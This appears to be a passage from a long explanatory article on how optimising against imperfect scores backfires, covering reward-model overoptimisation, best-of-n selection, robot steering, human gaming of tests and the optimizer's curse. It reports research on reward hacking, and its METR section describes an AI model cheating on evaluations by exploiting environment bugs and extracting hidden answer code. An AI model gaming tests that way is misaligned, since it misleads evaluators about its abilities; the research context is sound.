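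They then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Llama was so unlikely to generate the highest-scoring one they found that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem requires the opposite, a large increase in score with little divergence.

These tests measured the tails of the score rather than the error. The two usually have similar tails, but the error can be harmful even when the score is light-tailed. In the three-answer example, scores run only from 0.48 to 0.64, and quality still falls by half. A sample of 16,000 is also likely to miss any exploit that appears less than once in 16,000 answers.

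### The measured rise and fall

The standard evidence that optimising a reward model can backfire comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring real quality at many levels of optimisation would have required many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then graded the answers the proxies favoured. As optimisation against the proxies increased, the gold score first rose and then fell.

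For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the fitted curve holds that far out, the gold score returns to its starting value when d is e times larger than at the peak, or when KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times larger.

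Gao and colleagues found that larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same KL. Reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, but the two methods gave similar gold scores at a given proxy score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score.

The same curve fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Answer length was one suspected cause of the decline in quality, since models can learn that longer answers win comparisons. Correcting for length changed the trade-off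 between KL and quality, but it did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

### What more comparisons add

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gold scores of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain over the original model is at most

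**σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).**

The K in this formula is the KL divergence needed to shift a normal distribution, since raising its average by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats. The logarithm appears because the comparisons cover few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other answers, so their expected gold score is the average. The best of k normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log k) in expectation, which limits the gain from even perfect use of the data.

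The limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the KL budget in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, applied best-of-n at various values of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish between the two logarithmic fits for that proxy. The pattern persisted when they added noise that flipped a third of the preference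 labels and when the gold scores were visibly not normally distributed.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues show that developers can come close to the limit by using a proxy equal to the expected gold score given the comparisons. For such a proxy, m(u) = u, so a larger KL budget never lowers the expected gold score. A fall past the peak must come from differences between a trained reward model and this ideal, such as systematic mistakes about answers unlike those in its training data.

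### Robots with faulty simulators

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-n to a simulated robot arm, controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and passed the highest-scoring one to the robot. The tests covered 60 cases, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand, with ten attempts at each.

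The researchers then put one of three errors into the scoring simulator, while the robot's own environment stayed accurate. They added random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without breaking a safety rule, and how often it broke one.

| Scoring simulator | Safe completion | Safety violations |
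|---|---|---|
| No selection (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate, n = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions, n = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak, n = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong, n = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Selecting with a faulty simulator therefore still helped slightly on average, though less than selecting with an accurate one. When positions were noisy, the selected actions did about as well as random ones, which is expected if noise accounts for most of the differences in score.

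The reversals appear in particular groups of tasks. When the arm was too strong, safe completion in the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A larger run with 18 attempts per case showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%. In a task where the robot hands over a can of soda, safe completion with noisy positions fell from five attempts in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results. In the tasks near people, the predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so these tasks don't show the usual pattern in which the proxy rises while the goal falls.

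Their clearest evidence is a count of individual chosen actions that the simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a rule. Between n = 5 and n = 75, this count rose from 95 to 161 with noisy positions, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm, and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A filter that rejects actions predicted to be unsafe can't remove these, because the prediction is wrong.

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βU/σ), where σ is the typical spread of the scores. A higher β favours the top scorer more strongly. At n = 75, the best settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. No setting was best for every error. Each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the researchers chose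 the best of four settings using the same attempts they report, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

Soft selection with a faulty simulator even did slightly better than strict selection with an accurate one, 53.0% against 49.8%. The difference may be chance, but the accurate simulator's score is also only a proxy, because it covers just the next five control steps of an attempt that can last 200.

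### Which mechanism fits

If a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, neither best-of-n sampling nor training against the model would ever lower quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong for their reward models.

Long-tailed errors in the reward model could explain the decline in gold score. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of long tails in the open reward models they tested, though they note that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have differed. Rare large errors that are independent of quality would explain a decline under best-of-n, but not under ideal KL-penalised training. Since Gao and colleagues found similar gold scores for both methods at a given proxy score, this explanation would hold only if real training were far from the ideal.

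The remaining explanation, which Kwa and colleagues favour, is that errors depend on quality. They suggest that answers with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, as answer C does. Research on robots gives more direct support. Khattar and colleagues cite Luo and others (2026), who found that a learned visual critic scored some failures above real successes, so optimising against it made robots act on the wrong object more often. They also cite Bakshi and Bose (2026), who found that best-of-n with a reward learned from human preferences can do worse than taking a single action. Errors that are independent of quality can't cause this in a single choice, but a robot makes many choices in a row, so the argument doesn't apply exactly.

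With a synthetic gold scorer, researchers can test this more directly, because they can compute both scores for every answer and plot m(u) before any optimisation. Unlike the error U − V, this plot has a clear meaning even when the two scores are on different scales. If the gold score dips at high proxy scores in the original model's answers, best-of-n is only exposing that dip. If the gold score rises throughout and training still lowers quality, training must have changed m(u).

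### What changes when the model learns

Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000. Training has no such limit. Under the ideal solution, the exploit becomes more common than the ordinary answers that make up most of the model's output once its score exceeds theirs by about 14λ. But a real training run uses only answers the model produces, and the exploit may never be among them.

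Wahi uses a model with five possible outputs to compare best-of-n selection, training and rewriting the prompt. Average quality starts at 0.31. In one version, the reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n raises quality to 0.68 at n = 8, but from n = 87 quality is below its starting value. With ideal training, quality peaks at 0.67 and then declines, while a restricted form of optimisation that stands in for prompt changes ends at 0.60. In the other version, the reward model overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n and training lower quality from the start, and the restricted method ends at 0.04. Limiting how far a method can shift the model's outputs therefore helps only if the reward model's serious errors are on outputs the original model rarely produces.

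Prompt changes can also exploit a scorer. Wahi reports a system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Real training also changes many answers at once, because they all depend on the same parameters. An update that makes one high-scoring answer more likely can also change the probabilities of answers with quite different scores, so m(u) need not stay fixed as it does under best-of-n. Selection is also easier to undo, because a developer who finds a fault in the scorer can replace it and choose again from the same model, while a trained model has to be retrained or restored from an earlier version.

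Reinforcement learning can also reverse the relationship between proxy and goal because different behaviours compete for an agent's time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat faces. According to Aouad and colleagues, the paper traces the divergence between proxy and goal to the point where optimisation pushes the policy onto a face on which the two disagree.

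For example, suppose an agent spends a share x of its time reading, a share y checking, and the rest idle. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is x + 2y. If the agent starts out fully idle and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it adds two units of reading for every unit of checking, and both the proxy and the goal rise. At x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, it has no idle time left, and the goal is 1.33. The agent can then raise the proxy only by replacing checking with reading, which lowers the goal to 1.00 by the time it only reads.

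## Measures that people and AI systems can game

In the mixed populations described earlier, nobody chose to have an unreliable score. But when people know what a selector rewards, some of them will raise their scores without improving on the goal. This changes the curve m(u), so records from before the rule no longer represent the cases the selector chooses from.

Suppose honest scores follow a standard normal distribution and equal the goal, so that m(u) = u. The selector then announces a threshold, and 1% of cases start to cheat. Their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, regardless of their goal values.

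| Bar | Share scoring at least this | Cheats among those | Mean goal if cheats average 0 | Mean goal if cheats average −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 17% | 6% | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 27% | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 79% | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 98% | 0.08 | −0.90 |

With each extra point of score, the odds that a case cheated rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the cheats are a cross-section of the population and average 0 on the goal, the average goal value of cases above the bar peaks at 1.76, when the bar is 1.8. As the bar rises further, that average falls towards the population average, but not below it. If mainly weak cases cheat, and the cheats average −1 on the goal, the cases above a bar of 3 are worse on average than a random draw from the population.

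Stricter policing only raises the score at which cheats become as common as honest cases. In this example, that score is 3.03. If the selector deters nine cheats in ten, it rises to 3.80, and cheats still make up 83% of cases above 4.

People can also game a threshold by taking more risk. Suppose fund managers' returns are normally distributed, and half the managers are good, with a mean return of 1, while the other half are bad, with a mean return of 0. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, a manager who returns exactly 3 has a 92% chance of being good. If the bad managers raise their standard deviation to 3 by making bigger bets, that chance drops to 40%, and only one in eight managers who return 3 or more is good.

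### Interest rates and risky borrowers

A rule can attract the wrong cases even if nobody cheats. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss (1981) showed that a lender who raises the interest rate can earn less because safe borrowers leave.

For example, suppose ten borrowers each want $100 for a year and have no other assets. Eight have safe projects that always return $120. The other two have risky projects that return $150 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so their expected return is also $120. At an interest rate of 20%, all ten borrow, and the lender collects an average of $115.20 per loan. At 21%, the safe projects no longer cover the repayment, so only the risky borrowers remain. The lender then collects an average of $96.80 per loan, less than the $100 she lent. She would have to charge 44% to collect an average of $115.20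 again.

The rate also affects what borrowers do with the money. A borrower who could choose either project would expect to repay a fifth less with the risky one. That saving is $22 at a rate of 10% and $24 at 20%, so a higher rate makes the risky project more attractive. Stiglitz and Weiss concluded that lenders may hold the rate down and refuse some applicants who are willing to pay more.

The lender's return rises and then falls as the interest rate goes up, but the proxy never worked. Borrowers willing to pay more than 20% have an 80% chance of repaying, compared with 100% for the others. Raising the rate increases the return at first only because the same borrowers pay more.

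### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. From 1996, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it later made pupils in some grades repeat a year if their scores were too low. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used pupils' answers to every question to look for teachers and administrators who had cheated.

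An unusually large gain in scores could come from cheating or excellent teaching, so Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs together. One was a large gain followed by a small gain or a decline the next year, since cheating raises scores without adding knowledge that pupils could carry forward. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated. But among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, large gains that later disappeared were far more common than expected from that weak relationship, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

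They estimated that cheating affected 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year. These figures are probably too low. When they simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time.

Cheating increased where the new rules put pressure on schools. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the cheating rate by 0.65 percentage points and the promotion rule by 0.43, compared with a typical rate of 1.1%. (These figures follow from the regression table, but the paper's text swaps them.) Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

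In 2002 the district let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Specially trained staff retested 117 classrooms a few weeks after the original test and closely guarded the answer sheets. The table shows gains since the previous year, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Classrooms | Reading: original test | Reading: retest | Maths: original test | Maths: retest |
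|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In reading, the group with the largest original gains had learned much less than the group whose gains were 8 points smaller. Jacob and Levitt sorted the classrooms partly by their answer patterns, so this difference doesn't establish that m(u) dips. A district that looked only at gains would have selected a mixture of likely cheats and good teachers. The retest can't show the proportions because the researchers chose how many of each to include. The likely cheats also did no worse than the randomly chosen classrooms.

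The classrooms with ordinary gains and suspicious answers had the worst real results, but cheating on the original test had moved their scores from the bottom of the scale to near the average. A district that rewarded only the largest gains would not have rewarded them. Gamed scores therefore aren't always concentrated at the very top. When a rule rewards reaching a fixed level, people have little reason to go far beyond it.

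### When a score measures skill at gaming

A score can stay informative even when people game it. If everyone inflates their score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If better candidates can also raise their scores more easily, they can stay ahead. The score becomes less informative when something other than quality makes some people better at gaming it than others.

Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) models people who differ in their natural behaviour, meaning what they would do without incentives, and in their ability to game a measure. As the stakes rise or the measure becomes easier to manipulate, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour.

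Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a linear version. In this article's terms,

U = V + kA,

where A is gaming ability and k is larger when the decision depends more on the score or the score is easier to manipulate. If V and A each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the correlation between score and goal is

(1 + kρ) / √(1 + 2kρ + k²).

| Strength of response, k | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
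|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The correlation turns negative only if worse candidates tend to be better at gaming and k is greater than −1/ρ. If both conditions hold and V and A are jointly normal, m(u) falls across the whole range of scores, so lowering the cutoff doesn't help. A pilot study wouldn't reveal the problem, because k is zero when nothing is at stake, and the score then matches V perfectly.

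A selector can use new data to correct for gaming, but each correction changes how much people game. Suppose ρ = 0, both traits average zero, and the selector estimates the goal as βU. Let k be 0.935β. If she uses the pilot's estimate, β = 1, her average squared error is 0.87, compared with 1 if she ignores the score. If she keeps re-estimating β from new data, it settles at 0.70 and her error falls to 0.30. She would do better to commit to β = 0.61, which lowers her error to 0.27 because people game less. Frankel and Kartik prove that if re-estimation can settle at only one positive weight, the best weight is always below it. This commitment is hard to keep because, at β = 0.61, re-estimating from new data would give about 0.76, so the selector will be tempted to raise the weight.

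Gaming can improve selection when the people who respond most to a measure are also better at the work it leaves out. Dinerstein and Opper, in *Screening with Multitasking*, studied a reform in New York City that gave pupils' test results more weight in decisions about teachers' tenure. Teachers raised the measured results and put less effort into work that the decision didn't count. But the teachers who raised their results most were also better at improving the outcomes that the reform didn't target, and they became more likely to get tenure. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that the response removed 28% of the loss in screening efficiency caused by measuring only part of the work. The shift in effort did some harm to pupils while their teachers were still on probation.

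### Why a sharper test can attract more gaming

In the journal editor example, better measurement made the strictest bar more harmful even though nobody was gaming it. Si and Zhou (2026) show in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* that better measurement can also do harm by encouraging weak applicants to game the test.

In this model, applicants know their own quality and can prepare to raise their expected score, which is easier for better applicants. The selector sees the score with some noise and approves everyone above a bar. When the test is noisy, applicants who prepare may still fail through bad luck. A more precise test reduces that risk, so more applicants find preparation worthwhile. Those who meet the selector's standard were already preparing, so the additional applicants who prepare fall below it.

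In one of their examples, applicants' quality is spread evenly between 5 and 15. The selector gains an approved applicant's quality minus 11, so she loses by approving anyone below 11. Solving their equilibrium conditions with Laplace noise gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of noise | Lowest quality that prepares | Share approved | Mean quality of the approved | Selector's gain per applicant |
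|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 36% | 12.2 | 0.43 |
| 3.6 | 9.8 | 45% | 12.0 | 0.46 |
| 3.0 | 9.0 | 51% | 11.9 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 | 8.0 | 62% | 11.5 | 0.33 |
| Almost 0 | 7.8 | 72% | 11.4 | 0.28 |

More precision helps at first because the selector rejects fewer good applicants by mistake. Once those mistakes are rare, each further improvement prevents few of them but still brings in more weak applicants who prepare.

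The value of a more accurate test reverses here, but none of the four reversals occurs. At every noise level in the table, a higher score still indicates a better applicant on average, because better applicants prepare more and the noise is log-concave.

The result depends on how the selector decides. A yes-or-no decision gives applicants a reason either to aim for the bar or to give up, and precision changes who aims for it. Si and Zhou describe a different model, in which rewards rise smoothly with reputation. In that model, more precision encourages more effort but never hurts the selector. The harm also disappears if she can commit to a high bar in advance. If she can't, she approves everyone with a given score as long as applicants with that score are worth approving on average, and weak applicants take advantage of this.

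Adding noise to a signal can lead strong applicants who want to stand out to spend more on it. *Noisy signaling* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) found this effect in both theory and an experiment.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

AI systems can game tests too. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

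| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR doesn't think Sol is significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

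The three estimates show that gaming can change a score by a factor of more than 20, but not that higher scores go with lower ability. To show that, METR would need to compare the real abilities of many models with different raw scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Ranking models by raw success could therefore put Sol first, even though the stricter count puts it behind Mythos. This comparison is only suggestive, because it involves few models and the confidence interval for Sol's stricter estimate is wide.

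Cheating is likely to distort scores most on the hardest tasks, for the same reason that cheats dominate the top of the scale in the example of the 1%. Suppose a model exploits a bug in 5% of its runs on any task, and this always works. If it solves an easy task in 80% of its other runs, cheating accounts for 6% of its successes. If it solves a harder task in only 5% of its other runs, cheating accounts for 51%, and if it solves one in 1%, cheating accounts for 84%. A model's apparent ability on long, difficult tasks may then depend mostly on whether the tests have bugs it can find.

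Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that an automatic checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. METR believes that prompts and task instructions influence how often a model cheats, so a relationship between score and ability found in one test setup may not hold in another.

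Evaluators could look for a reversal directly with a retest like Chicago's. They would fix the known bugs, rerun models from the whole range of raw scores, and check whether the highest scorers do worse than those just below them. They would have to choose the models by raw score alone, because selecting models already suspected of cheating would recreate the problem with the Chicago groups.

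## Finding the turning point and selecting differently

Once a selector knows m(u), from a retest or from old records, she can rank cases by m(u) instead of u. For a fixed number of places, no other rule that uses only the score gives a higher average value of the goal. As with the correction for regression to the mean, this changes her choices only if m(u) falls over some range of u. Otherwise it only corrects her forecast.

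### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the forecasting problem "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. If three options are all worth 0, and the estimates are unbiased with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who chooses that option and believes the estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

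Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that when we choose the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, its true value does not exceed its estimate on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and the chosen option's true value is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

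The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures for the case of three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ.

| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
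| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic but doesn't mean the optimizer decides badly. Naive estimates are still common. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two evaluated a policy with a method known to overstate its benefits because of the curse.

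Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution of true values and ranking the options by the resulting expected values. This changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, even if a higher estimate always raises an option's own expected value. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one.

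The remedy requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim objects, "where do you get these pdf's?" A selector who uses a threshold needs these distributions mainly at the highest scores, where she has the fewest cases.

### What data can establish about m(u)

In the earlier population where 10% of the scores were unreliable, the mean goal value among cases above the bar fell from 1.26 at a bar of 2 to 0.82 at a bar of 3. Only 2% of cases score 3 or more, so a random sample of 1,000 cases with known outcomes has about 20 of them. Their average has a standard error of roughly 0.2, which is barely small enough to detect the fall.

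A selector can do much better than judging a random sample by scoring many cases and judging only those near the top. This works because selecting on the score leaves m(u) unchanged. Suppose she accepts a share α and wants to check that fewer than 10% of the accepted cases were accepted because of some rare fault in the score. If she judges a random sample and finds no fault, she needs about 30/α cases to be 95% confident. For the top 1 in 5,000, that is 150,000 cases. If she instead scores 150,000 cases and judges only the 30 that pass, finding no fault gives her the same confidence. She judges far fewer cases but has to score many, which is worthwhile when a machine does the scoring.

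Her judgements must be better than the score, though. If a judge shares some of the score's errors, her average verdict at score u is m(u) plus her expected error at that score. Shared errors make this second term rise with u, so her verdicts can keep improving while the goal falls. For example, a second reward model that gives higher scores to the same empty phrases as the first would overrate the same outputs. A dip that shows up despite shared errors is probably real, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

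Outcomes can also mislead if the cases with known outcomes had to pass some other test. If the selector calibrates on applicants who passed an interview as well as the test, she learns m(u) only for people who passed interviews. Conditioning on the data doesn't necessarily account for how selection produced the data, although *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a long-standing view that Bayesian estimates need no correction for selection because they already condition on the data.

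Fitting a curve to the tail of the errors is the weakest of these approaches. It requires cases where both score and goal are known, and it extrapolates to errors larger than any in the data. A good fit can show that, within the observed range, errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, but it can't rule out a fault that hasn't appeared yet or establish that the error is independent of the goal.

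### Where to put the bar

Suppose the selector must use a threshold and wants the highest average goal. The formula for π′(t) then says to stop raising the bar where m(t) = π(t), so that cases exactly at the bar are as good as the average of those above it. Differentiating once more at such a point gives

π″(t) = −[f(t)/P(U ≥ t)] · m′(t),

so the point is a peak if m(u) is still rising there. The best bar therefore comes before the score at which individual cases are best. In the Cauchy example, the best bar is 1, although the chance of skill peaks at a score of 1.62. In the population with unreliable scores, the best bar is about 1.77, although the expected goal peaks near 2.5.

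A selector can check this condition using only the cases she accepted. If those that barely passed are doing better than the average accepted case, her bar is too high.

The check can fail because it only considers papers at the current bar. An editor whose bar is at A will find that her A papers are worse than her accepted papers on average, which suggests that she should raise the bar. Raising it to A+ would increase the average but leave her with only 10 papers. Lowering it to A− would also increase the average and leave her with 130.

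Maximizing the average may also be the wrong aim. If each accepted case costs c and places are unlimited, the selector should accept every case with m(u) above c, even if many of them lower the average.

### Accepting a band of scores

If m(u) falls at high scores, a selector can skip the scores where m(u) is low. In the journal, accepting only papers graded A− or A+ gives 90 papers with an average of 7.00, while filling 90 places from the top of the ranking gives an average of 6.56. But if the editor has 130 places to fill, skipping the A papers doesn't help, because they are better than the B+ papers that would replace them.

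The population with unreliable scores has the same problem in continuous form. Each of these rules accepts 8% of cases.

| Rule | Mean goal of the accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores above 1.77, the best single bar | 1.28 |
| Scores between about 1.6 and 3.3 | 1.39 |
| Highest expected goal, knowing which scores are reliable | 1.62 |

The band recovers about a third of what the selector would gain from knowing which scores are reliable. If she can find out how each score came about, for example by asking how many trades are behind a fund manager's record, she should do that before rejecting high scores.

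Lagziel and Lehrer give the exact condition under which a selector never needs a band. Their selector can accept as many cases as she likes, and each gives her positive or negative utility. A threshold is the best rule for every utility function that increases with the goal if and only if, for any two sets of scores with one entirely above the other, the goal's distribution in the higher set first-order stochastically dominates its distribution in the lower set. If the selector is also risk-averse, a weaker form of dominance is enough. For a selector who cares only about the average, it is enough that m(u) never falls.

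Their condition fails whenever the goal is continuous and bounded and the error takes only finitely many values. In one of their examples, the goal is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the error is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The error is therefore +0.5 for every positive score and −0.5 for every negative score. Accepting scores from −0.5 to 0 and from 0.5 to 1 selects exactly the cases whose goal is positive. This gains an average of 1/8 per case in the population, compared with 1/16 for accepting all scores above the best threshold.

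A practical weakness of band rules is that they reward people for scoring lower, so an author who expected an A would want to make the paper slightly worse. Lagziel and Lehrer note that thresholds are simple, transparent and less vulnerable to manipulation. But bands can also arise as a response to manipulation. *Noisy Agents* (Espinosa and Ray, 2018) studies an employer who decides whom to keep when workers can spend resources to add noise to their results or remove it. A simple threshold is almost never an equilibrium in this model. In the equilibrium they find, the employer keeps workers with moderate results and replaces those whose results are very bad or suspiciously good.

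### Adding noise and measuring again

A selector who can't use a band may be able to imitate one by adding random noise to the grades. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove in *Screening Dominance* that noise with two possible values can improve threshold selection. Suppose the editor's bar is at A, and she tosses a coin for each paper to decide whether to raise or lower its grade by one step. Half of the A− papers now pass, half of the A papers fail, and the A+ papers pass either way. She publishes 70 papers averaging 6.71, compared with 50 papers averaging 6.20 without the coin.

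The noise helps only because the bar was badly placed. *A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019), an earlier version of the work, adds that extra noise can only hurt once the selector uses the best possible rule. A selector who benefits from a coin flip could do better by using what she knows about m(u) directly.

A new, independent measurement is more useful. If the editor sends her 130 papers graded A− or better to new referees and keeps the same cutoff, 85 pass again, with an average of 6.95. Each pass is separate evidence, as it is when firms' luck is redrawn each period.

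More rounds don't always help if the selector also changes the bars. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove in *Dynamic screening* that adding one round can produce a worse selection, while adding many rounds leads to the best possible selection. For example, an editor who publishes about 1% of papers can accept only those graded A+ in a single round, which gives 10 papers averaging 7.00. If she instead requires an A− in the first round and an A in the second, she gets 13 papers averaging 6.69. Only overrated papers could pass the second round, so it gave her no information about which survivors were better.

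### Softer selection from a language model

A developer using best-of-n can stop at a smaller n, or keep n large and select less strictly. Soft best-of-n, which Khattar and colleagues tried on robots, does the second. It picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(sU), where s sets how strict the selection is. With a fixed s and a very large n, it approaches the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of weight 1/s.

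Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a method for choosing these settings, which they call HedgeTune. The developer first collects answers with both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a more expensive evaluator, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. Let v(y) be the average true score of answers at percentile y, with y running from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, the expected true score stops changing when

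∫ v(y)(1 + n log y) y^(n−1) dy = 0,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. HedgeTune solves this equation for n. It solves similar equations for soft best-of-n and for a variant that draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson number, and keeps the top scorer. This variant has only one setting to tune. With scores as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

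The expected true reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point. In the earlier example with rare errors of +1 and −1, the average goal rises, falls and then rises again as n grows. This contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that there is at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if m(u) changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a developer who solves the equation may find a minimum, or a peak that isn't the highest, so she should plot the whole curve.

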